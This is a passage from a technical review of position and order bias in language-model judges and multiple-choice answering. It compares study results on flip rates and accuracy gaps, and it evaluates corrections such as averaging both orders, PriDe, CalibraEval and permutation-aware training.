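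Gaps this small are hard to rank. With 500 questions, if a tenth of a model's answers changed at random between any two positions, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.3 points. The 19 other documents were also picked at random from the same dataset, so many were probably easy to rule out.

### Size, knowledge and training

A steady fall in the gap would still not show that size caused it, partly because "size" can mean either total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ebadian and colleagues list 3.3 billion active parameters for the first and 22 billion for the second. In order of total parameters, the average MMLU gaps of the five Qwen3 models are 20.7, 5.4, 8.2, 3.8 and 6.6. In order of active parameters, they are 20.7, 8.2, 5.4, 6.6 and 3.8, which is much closer to a steady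 decline. Computation per token may therefore matter more than total parameters, though five models are too few to be sure.

Larger models also answer more questions correctly in any order, which shrinks the accuracy gap between positions even if their bias stays the same. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly in any order and chooses A on the rest scores 100% when the correct answer is always at A and 60% when it is never at A, a gap of 40 points. If the model answers 95% correctly in any order and still chooses A on the rest, the gap is 5 points. In the additive model, the same bonus changes fewer answers because fewer questions are close.

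DeepSeek-V4 may still have a preference for B that its knowledge usually outweighs. Its gaps on MMLU were small when it worked step by step, but in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time when it could not see the question.

Models of different sizes also tend to differ in developer, training data and year of release. Among the judges in PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found the strongest preference for first place in two of the smaller ones, Qwen2.5-7B (+0.48) and Llama 3.1 8B (+0.30), as expected if bias shrinks with scale. But newer models are not reliably less biased. In *BayesJudge*, the estimated preference for the text shown second was about four times as large for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for the older GPT-4o-mini. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* finds that when models write multiple-choice questions, the larger ones often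 spread the correct answers less evenly across the answer positions.

### Two experiment designs, one with a planted flaw

Multiple-choice questions about facts are a fairly easy test for current models. Ebadian and colleagues chose a harder one, in which a judge compares two nearly identical experiment designs and has to say which is more methodologically sound. They built the pairs in four steps:

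1. A language model extracted the details of an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and rewrote them as a proposal, typically of about 1,050 words.
2. It planned one methodological flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text.
3. Further model calls checked that the original matched the paper, that the edit changed the experiment itself, that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper and that no accidental clue gave it away.
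4. The researchers removed pairs that some models had already judged correctly in both orders.

This left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. In some pairs, the edited design changes a second factor along with the one under study, so the cause of the result is unclear. In others, one method is tuned more than the one it is compared with, or test data leaks into training.

The labels are not perfect. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, based on 210 pairs, each reviewed by one person with graduate training in machine learning. For the pairs they did not judge valid, reviewers often considered both designs defensible. Wrong labels lower a judge's accuracy, but they do not explain a flip, because a judge unaffected by order would still pick the same design both times.

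A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time in a single order and 25% of the time in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% in a single order and 43% in both. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scored about 86% to 88% in a single order and 78% to 79% in both. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those pairs. If they count as errors instead, Fable 5's score in both orders drops to 73.5%.

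Each pair has one right answer, so a verdict flips exactly when the judge is right in only one order. Ebadian and colleagues report how many such pairs each model had, and the flip rates below are those counts divided by 1,858. The last column comes from a check of the models' reasoning on those pairs.

| Model | Flip rate | Reasoning identified the planted flaw when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
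| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.4% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 28.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 28.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 92.0% |

The two Qwen3 models flipped equally often, although one has nearly eight times as many parameters as the other. Among the Opus models, the flip rate rose from 33% in version 4.5 to 47% in version 4.6, then fell to 23% in version 4.7 and to between 16% and 20% in Opus 5.

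Random variation could produce totals like these. A judge with a 66% chance of being right on every prompt, whatever the order, would be right in both orders about 44% of the time, almost exactly Opus 4.6's score. Ebadian and colleagues generally collected only one verdict per order, so the totals cannot rule this out. The direction of the flips can rule it out, because random variation would not favour either order. The flips were usually one-sided, and the right verdict often came when the sound design was shown first.

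Ebadian and colleagues also had the models score each design alone, from 0 to 100, so order could not matter. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than in pairwise judging (measured per order). Opus 5 did best at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, presumably because order had already lowered its pairwise accuracy so much. Which pairs a model got right correlated only weakly between the two methods (0.17 to 0.26). Seeing both designs lets a judge find the 2% of the text that differs and concentrate on it, instead of having to notice the flaw unaided.

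### What reasoning changes

Brief reasoning helps in multiple choice. In the MMLU tests, working step by step reduced the gap for six of the eight models without examples and for seven of the eight with five examples. Without examples, the gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. With five examples, GPT-5.2's gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

The claim that reasoning models are nearly immune rests on much narrower evidence. Li and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same developer. In multiple choice, reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already so even that there was little room for improvement, and the model scored lower with reasoning than without. Li and colleagues suggest that it overthought simple questions.

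Both models' performance also became more even across positions in the 20-document test. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. They attribute the improvement in about two thirds of these questions to better handling of conflicting documents or better recognition of the relevant one. But they chose the questions by the total number of right answers across all five positions, so the analysis mainly explains why reasoning raised accuracy, not why position mattered less.

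*Tampered ML* provides a counterexample to the idea that reasoning shrinks the bias. All the models reasoned before each verdict, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the pairs when their order was swapped. Opus 4.6 had the highest flip rate in the table at its maximum reasoning effort.

Reasoning can strengthen a preference for one position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this on choices that reveal a model's attitude to risk and have no right answer. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. Reasoning also made the choices more deterministic, which could enlarge the position estimate along with the other estimates, so position did not necessarily decide more of the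 choices. These small models were prompted to reason, and the results may not apply to models trained to do so.

Ebadian and colleagues tested whether models that were right in only one order had identified the flaw or had simply preferred the first design and been lucky. They took the 8,781 cases in which one of 19 models was right in exactly one order, and gave the model's reasoning from that order to a separate judge, Opus 4.7, along with a description of the planted flaw. The judge found that the reasoning identified both the planted change and the reason it was a flaw in 85.5% of cases. In another 14.4%, it found that the reasoning identified the right element but gave a different reason. Two other judges mostly agreed with these labels on a sample of 160 cases.

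The models had therefore usually found the flaw when the designs were in one order and chosen the flawed design when the order was reversed. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that the right answers were not just lucky guesses. The check supports this, but it doesn't rule out that the models favoured a position first and then found reasons for it. If a model leaned towards the first design and looked for something wrong with the second, it would find the flaw when the flawed design came second, because the two designs differ in almost nothing else. With the order reversed, the same lean would lead it to look for a defence of the flawed design.

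In its reasoning, one model called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag when the sound design came first, but praised the same exclusion as a solution when the sound design came second. In other cases, models defended a flawed design because it followed standard practice or had a more detailed description of its procedure. Order can therefore change how a model assesses the same feature as well as which design it picks, but this comparison can't show whether the assessment led to the choice or the choice led to the assessment.

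Order affected some models' reasoning and confidence even when it didn't change the verdict. Ebadian and colleagues found that, on pairs a model judged correctly in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Opus models, also visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longer reasoning did not simply cause the lower confidence, because Opus 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same.

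A bias towards the first design would explain this, since a model would need more reasoning to overcome it when the first design is flawed. Ebadian and colleagues suggest instead that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the original. Both explanations predict longer reasoning and more mistakes when the flawed design comes first. Putting an unrelated design before the pair could help distinguish the explanations, because it would take the first position without giving the model a flawed version to compare against.

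More reasoning effort raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders for every model with an adjustable setting, with smaller gains at higher settings. It could not make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most others at their best. But getting more pairs right in both orders doesn't necessarily mean fewer flips. If more effort raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% in each order, and the share it gets right in both orders from 60% to 70%, it still flips on 20% of pairs. Showing that effort reduces order sensitivity would require both figures at each setting.

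### Does difficulty explain the difference?

The two studies may differ because MMLU is easy for large models and *Tampered ML* is hard. Harder comparisons produce more close calls, which position can decide.

Results from other tests fit this well. *Maya a1* tested three small sets of easy classification items in every rotation of their three or five options. The instruction-tuned model gemma4-31b, which was right at least 96% of the time on each set, flipped on 0.9%, 2.4% and none of the items. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched off had flip rates of only 2% to 4%.

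Verdicts changed more often when the judgements were more subjective. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's reactions to advertising in chatbot replies, swapped the order of two versions of a reply. Opus 4.6 changed its verdict in 30% to 32% of cases on average, and GPT-5.4 in 21% to 28%. Ties were allowed, so some of these changes were to or from a tie rather than full reversals. GPT-5.4 changed its verdicts this often even though it was the only one of eight judges with no clear overall preference for either position.

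The two October studies also used different measures. Li and colleagues report differences in average accuracy, where flips in opposite directions cancel out, while *Tampered ML* counts every pair that a model got right in only one order. A few of the flips in *Tampered ML* would therefore not show up in an accuracy gap, but most models' flips were one-sided, so this can't explain the whole difference between the studies' results.

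The selection of pairs in *Tampered ML* probably explains more. The researchers removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders, and so without flipping. The reported flip rates therefore apply to a deliberately difficult set and would be lower over all the valid pairs. The removal most affects the models used in the selection, so it may also distort comparisons between models.

Ebadian and colleagues made the task easier without changing the designs. On 896 of the harder pairs, they told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one it was. Both models then answered correctly in both orders more often, and improved further when the prompt also named the type of flaw. Showing them reviews of each design, without hinting that one had been altered, also helped. Some of this gain may be chance, because the set consists of pairs that at least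 one of these two models or GPT-5.5 had failed the first time. Still, the results suggest that many of the original errors came from not knowing which of several concerns should decide the comparison.

Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, however. If it were, the hardest task should produce large order effects in every model. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), tested 19 models on such a task, predicting which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had rated higher. The benchmark has 92 pairs. They estimate that human experts would be right 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, managed 60% and most were close to chance. The models gave a probability for each prediction, at maximum reasoning effort. Baig and colleagues measured how far it moved, in percentage points, after a swap and after a repeat in the same order:

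| Model | Accuracy | Change after a swap | Change after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% | 17 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 25 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 24 | 19 |

Swapping the proposals moved Fable 5's and Kimi K3's probabilities no more than repeating the prompt did. Opus 5 predicted barely better than chance, but order had only a small effect on it. On the same pairs, swapping moved the probabilities of GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.6 a good deal more than repeating the prompt did. Opus 4.6 was one of the steadiest models when the prompt stayed the same, which makes it more likely that its many flips in *Tampered ML* came from order.

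These are changes in probability, not verdicts. A model that always answers close to 50% will show small changes even if a swap often flips its verdict. Baig and colleagues also report that models with larger changes after a swap tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. This correlation depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro and weakens to about −0.28 without it, so *TASTE* offers little support for the idea that better judgement by itself removes order effects.

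Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent robustness also varied by test. It had the lowest flip rate in the *Tampered ML* table but one of the largest changes on *TASTE*, though most of that change was random variation. Opus 4.6 was among the most consistent judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench but the least consistent of the 19 in the *Tampered ML* check.

Difficulty therefore accounts for part of the disagreement between the two studies. It explains why models with small gaps on MMLU, such as DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2, still flip on a fifth or more of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, but not why Opus 4.6 flips three times as often as GPT-5.4 on the same pairs. That difference is especially hard to attribute to difficulty because Opus 4.6's reasoning usually identifies the flaw when its judgement is right. How strongly order affects hard choices seems to vary from model to model, and neither a model's size nor its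 use of reasoning reliably predicts it.

A better test would give the same models pairs at several levels of difficulty, without removing the easy ones, and run each order several times with reasoning on and off. The newest models in *Tampered ML* and *TASTE* came out before September 2026, so it is unknown whether their successors still change their verdicts on hard comparisons when the order is swapped.

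## Ways to correct for order and what they leave

Order can affect the choices of even large models and models that use reasoning, so people who rely on those choices may still need a correction. PINE and Set-Based Prompting make the output independent of order, but they require access to the model's internal workings. Scoring each answer alone also removes the effect of answer order, but it made every model in *Tampered ML* less accurate. The other corrections still have the model compare answers, but change the prompts, adjust the probabilities or train the model further. Each depends on an assumption about the bias and fails where that assumption is wrong.

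### Random order

The easiest correction is to shuffle the options for every prompt, as Sana and colleagues did for each call to their judge. Its only requirement is that the user average the results over many items, because each verdict still depends on order.

For the judge that flips on 40 of 100 pairs, random order in effect decides each of those 40 by a coin toss, which adds a standard deviation of about 3 wins to each model's total. Over 10,000 pairs with the same flip rate, it adds about 32 wins, or 0.3% of the pairs. Random order is therefore good enough for comparing two models on a large benchmark, but not for deciding which of two answers to send to a customer.

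### Averaging over both orders

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost and removes the coin toss. If the judge returns probabilities, the user can average the log-odds. *BayesJudge* proves that two orders are enough to separate a fixed bonus for one place from the judge's view of the answers. In the additive model, the log-odds of X against Y are q + b when X comes first and q − b when it comes second, so

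[(q + b) + (q − b)]/2 = q

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the bonus exactly. If q is 0.4 and the bonus b is 1, the log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6. The two verdicts disagree, but the average of 0.4 shows that the judge leans slightly towards X. A single order could not show this, because log-odds of 1.4 might come from a much better answer or from a large bonus.

Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms gives nearly the same result here, 0.58 for X rather than 0.60. With two options, both averages always pick the same winner. With three or more, they can pick different winners, and only the average of the logarithms exactly cancels a fixed bonus for position.

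The calculation gives an answer even when the bonus is not fixed, because we can write any two log-odds as q + b and q − b. Suppose a judge spots a flaw in Y when X comes first, giving log-odds of 3 for X, but defends the same flaw in the other order, giving −1. The average is 1, which favours the right answer. But it combines a good reading with a bad one, and we can't infer from it what the judge would conclude if order had no effect.

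For the many judges that return only a verdict, BayesJudge uses many swapped pairs to estimate one position bonus per judge, along with the quality difference and the chance of a tie for each pair. A single bonus suits Claude Haiku 4.5 better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose flips went in both directions. The method also needs human raters who can call ties. If they have to pick a winner, a pair that divides them evenly looks the same as a pair that 80% of them would have called a tie.

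### Counting disagreements as ties

The usual rule for verdicts is to call a tie when the two orders disagree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does with GPT-5.1. In the additive model, a flip means only that the difference in quality is smaller than the judge's bonus, so the answers need not be about equally good. A strongly biased judge will therefore produce ties between answers that a better judge could separate. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined 929 ties from a Qwen judge at temperature zero, each based on four calls. In 905 of them, all four calls had chosen the answer shown first.

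Soumik (2026), in a different paper that is also called *Judging the Judges*, measured what the tie rule does to accuracy. Five judges compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels, in percent:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
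|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

On MT-Bench the human raters sometimes called ties too, so an extra tie could match their label. On LLMBar every pair has a better response, so a tie is always an error. The resulting loss comes from how ties are scored, so Soumik goes too far in advising against swapping on benchmarks of that kind. If each tie counted as half a right answer, pairs whose verdict flips with the order would earn the same credit on average as in a random order, without the chance variation.

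The number of ties also depends on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, the tie rule gave Claude Sonnet 4 ties on 32.8% of pairs. When the prompt asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, the share of ties fell to 12.5%, and agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish three kinds of tie. A tie is correct if the answers are equivalent, and reasonable if people also find it hard to choose between them. If people agree that one answer is better, a tie destroys information. Their study is about judges that favour answers with citations, not about order, but one could check the tie rule in the same way, by running it on pairs with a known difference in quality and counting the ties.

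A user can also discard the pairs on which the judge's choice changes with the order. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that picked the best image for each of 300 prompts. The model made the same choice in every order on only 46% of the prompts. Its advantage over a random choice was 0.123 on those prompts and 0.047 on all of them, which implies that it did no better than chance on the prompts that would be discarded. But the remaining items would be mostly easy ones, so an evaluation based only on them could overstate both the judge's reliability and the difference between two systems.

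### Rotating more than two options

Averaging over every order of n options takes n! prompts, or 24 for four options. The rotations from the flashlight example, known as cyclic shifts, take only n, or 4 for four options. The rotations pair each option once with each place and letter, so averaging the logarithms of the probabilities cancels any fixed bonus for a place or a letter. Zheng and colleagues averaged the probabilities themselves, which cancels the bonus only approximately. They found that other sets of four orders worked about as well, as long as each option was paired with each letter once.

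Cyclic shifts do not place each option before every other option equally often. In the flashlight question, flashlights come before hats in three of the four shifted orders but before insect spray in only one. If the model judges each option against those it has already read, some of the order effect will remain. Adding the reverse of each order balances every pair of options but doubles the number of times the question must be run.

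Exact balance may matter less than using several orders. When Xu and colleagues reordered the scores in a rubric, ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

Compared with ten readings of the rubric in its usual order, the balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval but by only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement with people mainly when the judge is strongly biased. Some of the gain may also come from finer scores. Ten different orders can average to 3.7 where ten identical readings give a whole number, and a finer score can correlate better with human ratings even if the judge has no bias.

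### PriDe: estimating the bias once

Running four orders for every question is expensive. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), which measures a model's preference for each letter on a few questions and corrects the rest by calculation. It treats the observed probability of a letter as a product:

P(observed letter) ∝ P(prior for the letter) × P(option beside it)

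The prior is the model's preference for the letter and its usual place, before the options' content has any effect. PriDe has four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and run each of them in all its cyclic shifts.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the shifts. Every option has stood beside every letter once, so the options contribute the same amount to each average. Any difference between the letters must come from the prior.
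3. Convert the averages into probabilities with softmax, and average these over the chosen questions.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide the probability of each letter by its prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the prior favours A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Observed divided by prior | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
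| Corrected probability | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When PriDe presents 5% of the questions in four orders and the rest in one, it needs an average of 1.15 prompts per question instead of four. It doesn't need the correct answers. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, it mostly changed answers that the model had given with low confidence, usually to the model's second choice. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

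PriDe assumes that a model's preference for a letter does not depend on the options or their order, and that it is similar from question to question. If a model favours A on half of the questions and D on the other half, the average prior is the same for both letters and PriDe corrects neither preference. Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior on one subject area and applied it to another. This still reduced the bias, but accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different, so they recommend a new estimate whenever the type of question changes.

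Another obstacle is that some models' probabilities are hidden. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate GPT-3.5's by sampling 100 answers. PriDe is also poorly suited to models that reason before they answer, because by then almost all the probability is on one letter. If A has a probability of 0.998 and B 0.001, dividing by the prior in the table leaves A far ahead, even if order influenced the reasoning that led to A.

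### CalibraEval: learning the shape of the correction

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, argue that a simple product is too crude a description of the bias. Their method, for judges that compare two answers, learns a correction curve g from three versions of each pair. Let p₀ be the probability of "A" in the usual prompt, p₁ its probability after the two lines trade places and each answer keeps its letter, and p₂ its probability after the answers trade places under fixed letters. An unbiased judge would have p₀ = p₁ and p₀ + p₂ = 1. CalibraEval looks for the curve that minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

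[g(p₀) + g(p₂) − 1]² + [g(p₀) − g(p₁)]² − λ[g(p₀) − g(p₂)]²

The last term, with λ = 0.5, rules out the useless solution of setting every probability to 0.5. The curve must never fall as the observed probability rises. Like PriDe, the method needs no correct answers.

These are the results for two judges on RewardBench. Kappa measures how well the verdicts agree after the letters and places are swapped, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

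| Judge | Correction | RStd | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 15.0 | 20.8 | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | PriDe | 7.5 | 27.7 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraEval | 6.5 | 30.3 | 68.1% |
| ChatGPT | None | 16.8 | 20.1 | 65.3% |
| ChatGPT | PriDe | 8.5 | 28.3 | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT | CalibraEval | 5.5 | 32.0 | 67.1% |

CalibraEval cut the net preference (RStd) by more than half but left most of the inconsistency. It adjusts the probability of "A" with a curve that never falls. With two options, such a curve can only move the cut-off above which "A" wins, and it sets the same cut-off for every pair, as PriDe does. If "A" gets 0.9 in both orders for one pair and 0.1 in both orders for another, no cut-off makes the verdicts on either pair consistent.

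For GPT-4o, kappa averaged 78.1 over three benchmarks without a correction, 77.5 with PriDe and 78.5 with CalibraEval. Li, Chu and colleagues suggest that PriDe's simple formula stops working on stronger models, but GPT-4o may also have had little net preference to remove.

CalibraEval uses fewer prompts than running both orders and averaging only if the user fits the curve on a sample of the pairs. The main experiments used every pair in three versions, which takes more prompts than averaging. Averaging also gives the same result after a swap by design, but Li, Chu and colleagues did not compare CalibraEval with it. With a 10% sample, CalibraEval needs about 1.2 prompts per pair, and ChatGPT kept over 85% of the improvement.

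CalibraEval's advantage over PriDe also disappeared in a later test. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B. On RewardBench, the uncorrected model kept 31.5% of its verdicts after a swap. PriDe raised this to 52.8% and CalibraEval only to 34.4%.

### Telling the model to ignore order

A prompt can ask the model to ignore the order. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and to consider them without bias. RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1, and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 66.3%. In 2024, Li, Chu and colleagues tried a longer instruction that also covered the length of the answers and the letters. Average kappa fell for five of six judges, including GPT-4o, and rose slightly for the sixth.

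Telling a model to ignore order has not become more useful with newer models. When Xu and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the scores in a rubric, 99% of the bias remained. Shopping agents also largely failed to follow such an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends one, along with swapping the answers.

An instruction that pushes the judge towards one position can have a larger effect. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* added a false hint favouring the answer shown second, which cut a Qwen judge's average preference for the first answer from 0.235 to 0.018. However, the user has to know the direction of the bias in advance. With the hint, the judge also chose the first answer in every call less often, but chose the second in every call more often.

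Strict instructions can also make judges miss differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen told judges to ignore citations, in increasingly strict prompts. Under the strictest prompts, worse answers with citations no longer won, but the judges also declared ties on pairs where human raters agreed that one answer was better. The judges still did well when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only such pairs would not have revealed the problem.

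### Training for invariance

Training can make a model less sensitive to order without adding computation to each later answer. Permutation-Aware GRPO builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Ordinary GRPO treats each order of a question as a separate prompt. The permutation-aware version compares answers across different orders of the same question and adds a reward when they agree. It uses both orders of a pair. For a four-option question, it uses the four cyclic shifts and one reversal.

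The table shows the share of MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same after a swap:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-Aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct answers, and the new parts added between 1 and 7 points. The first row also exaggerates the effect of training, because the untrained Llama answered directly while the trained one reasoned first. When it also reasoned first, the untrained model kept 68.2% of its verdicts.

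All three models were more accurate after training on all seven benchmarks. But the extra emphasis on consistency sometimes lowered accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO, by 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B on RewardBench and by 2.0 points for Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench.

Brown and McIlroy trained the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B for a different purpose, to make them more accurate with Set-Based Prompting. The choice of training objective turned out to be critical. Ordinary training, which only raises the probability of the correct answer, made accuracy worse. The successful version minimised

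loss = max(0, 1 − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer and n is that of the most probable wrong one. The loss reaches zero only when the correct answer leads by at least 1. After this training, both models answered more CommonsenseQA questions correctly in the order-free format than they had previously got right in at least one of two ordinary orders. The MMLU gains are weaker evidence, because Brown and McIlroy tested on the questions they had used for training.

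The training did little harm to general language ability, measured by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text. But it did not help with summaries. When the models received four passages of a company report as an unordered set, their summaries were clearly worse than those from ordinary prompts, both before and after training. The order of passages in a report carries meaning, and training on multiple-choice questions is unlikely to make up for losing it.

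### Consistent but wrong

A correction for order can favour agreement over accuracy, as the reward in Permutation-Aware GRPO shows. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, a judge's verdict gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus +1 if the verdicts in the two orders agree and −1 if they don't. The average reward is therefore 2 if the judge is right in both orders, 0 if it is wrong in both and −1 if it is right in only one. A judge that can't yet solve a pair therefore receives a higher reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in one.

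The results for Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench show what happened to its flips:

| Model | Flipped | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 68.5% | 26.2% | 5.3% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 23.8% | 54.8% | 21.4% |
| Trained, direct answer | 19.9% | 59.8% | 20.3% |
| Trained, with reasoning | 17.3% | 62.3% | 20.4% |

Reasoning alone removed most of the flips. About two thirds of the pairs that stopped flipping became consistently right, but the share of consistently wrong verdicts quadrupled. Training the model to answer directly had almost the same effect. Accuracy improved in every case, but many errors that swapping the order would once have exposed now looked like firm judgements because the model gave the same wrong verdict in both orders.

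Harder comparisons leave more of these errors. On JudgeBench, training raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict in both orders from 45.5% to 70.0%, and the share it judged correctly in both orders from 16.5% to 45.3%. It was still wrong in both orders on 24.7% of the pairs. A user who accepted only consistent verdicts would therefore get the wrong answer about a third of the time, and would need correct answers from another source to identify the errors.
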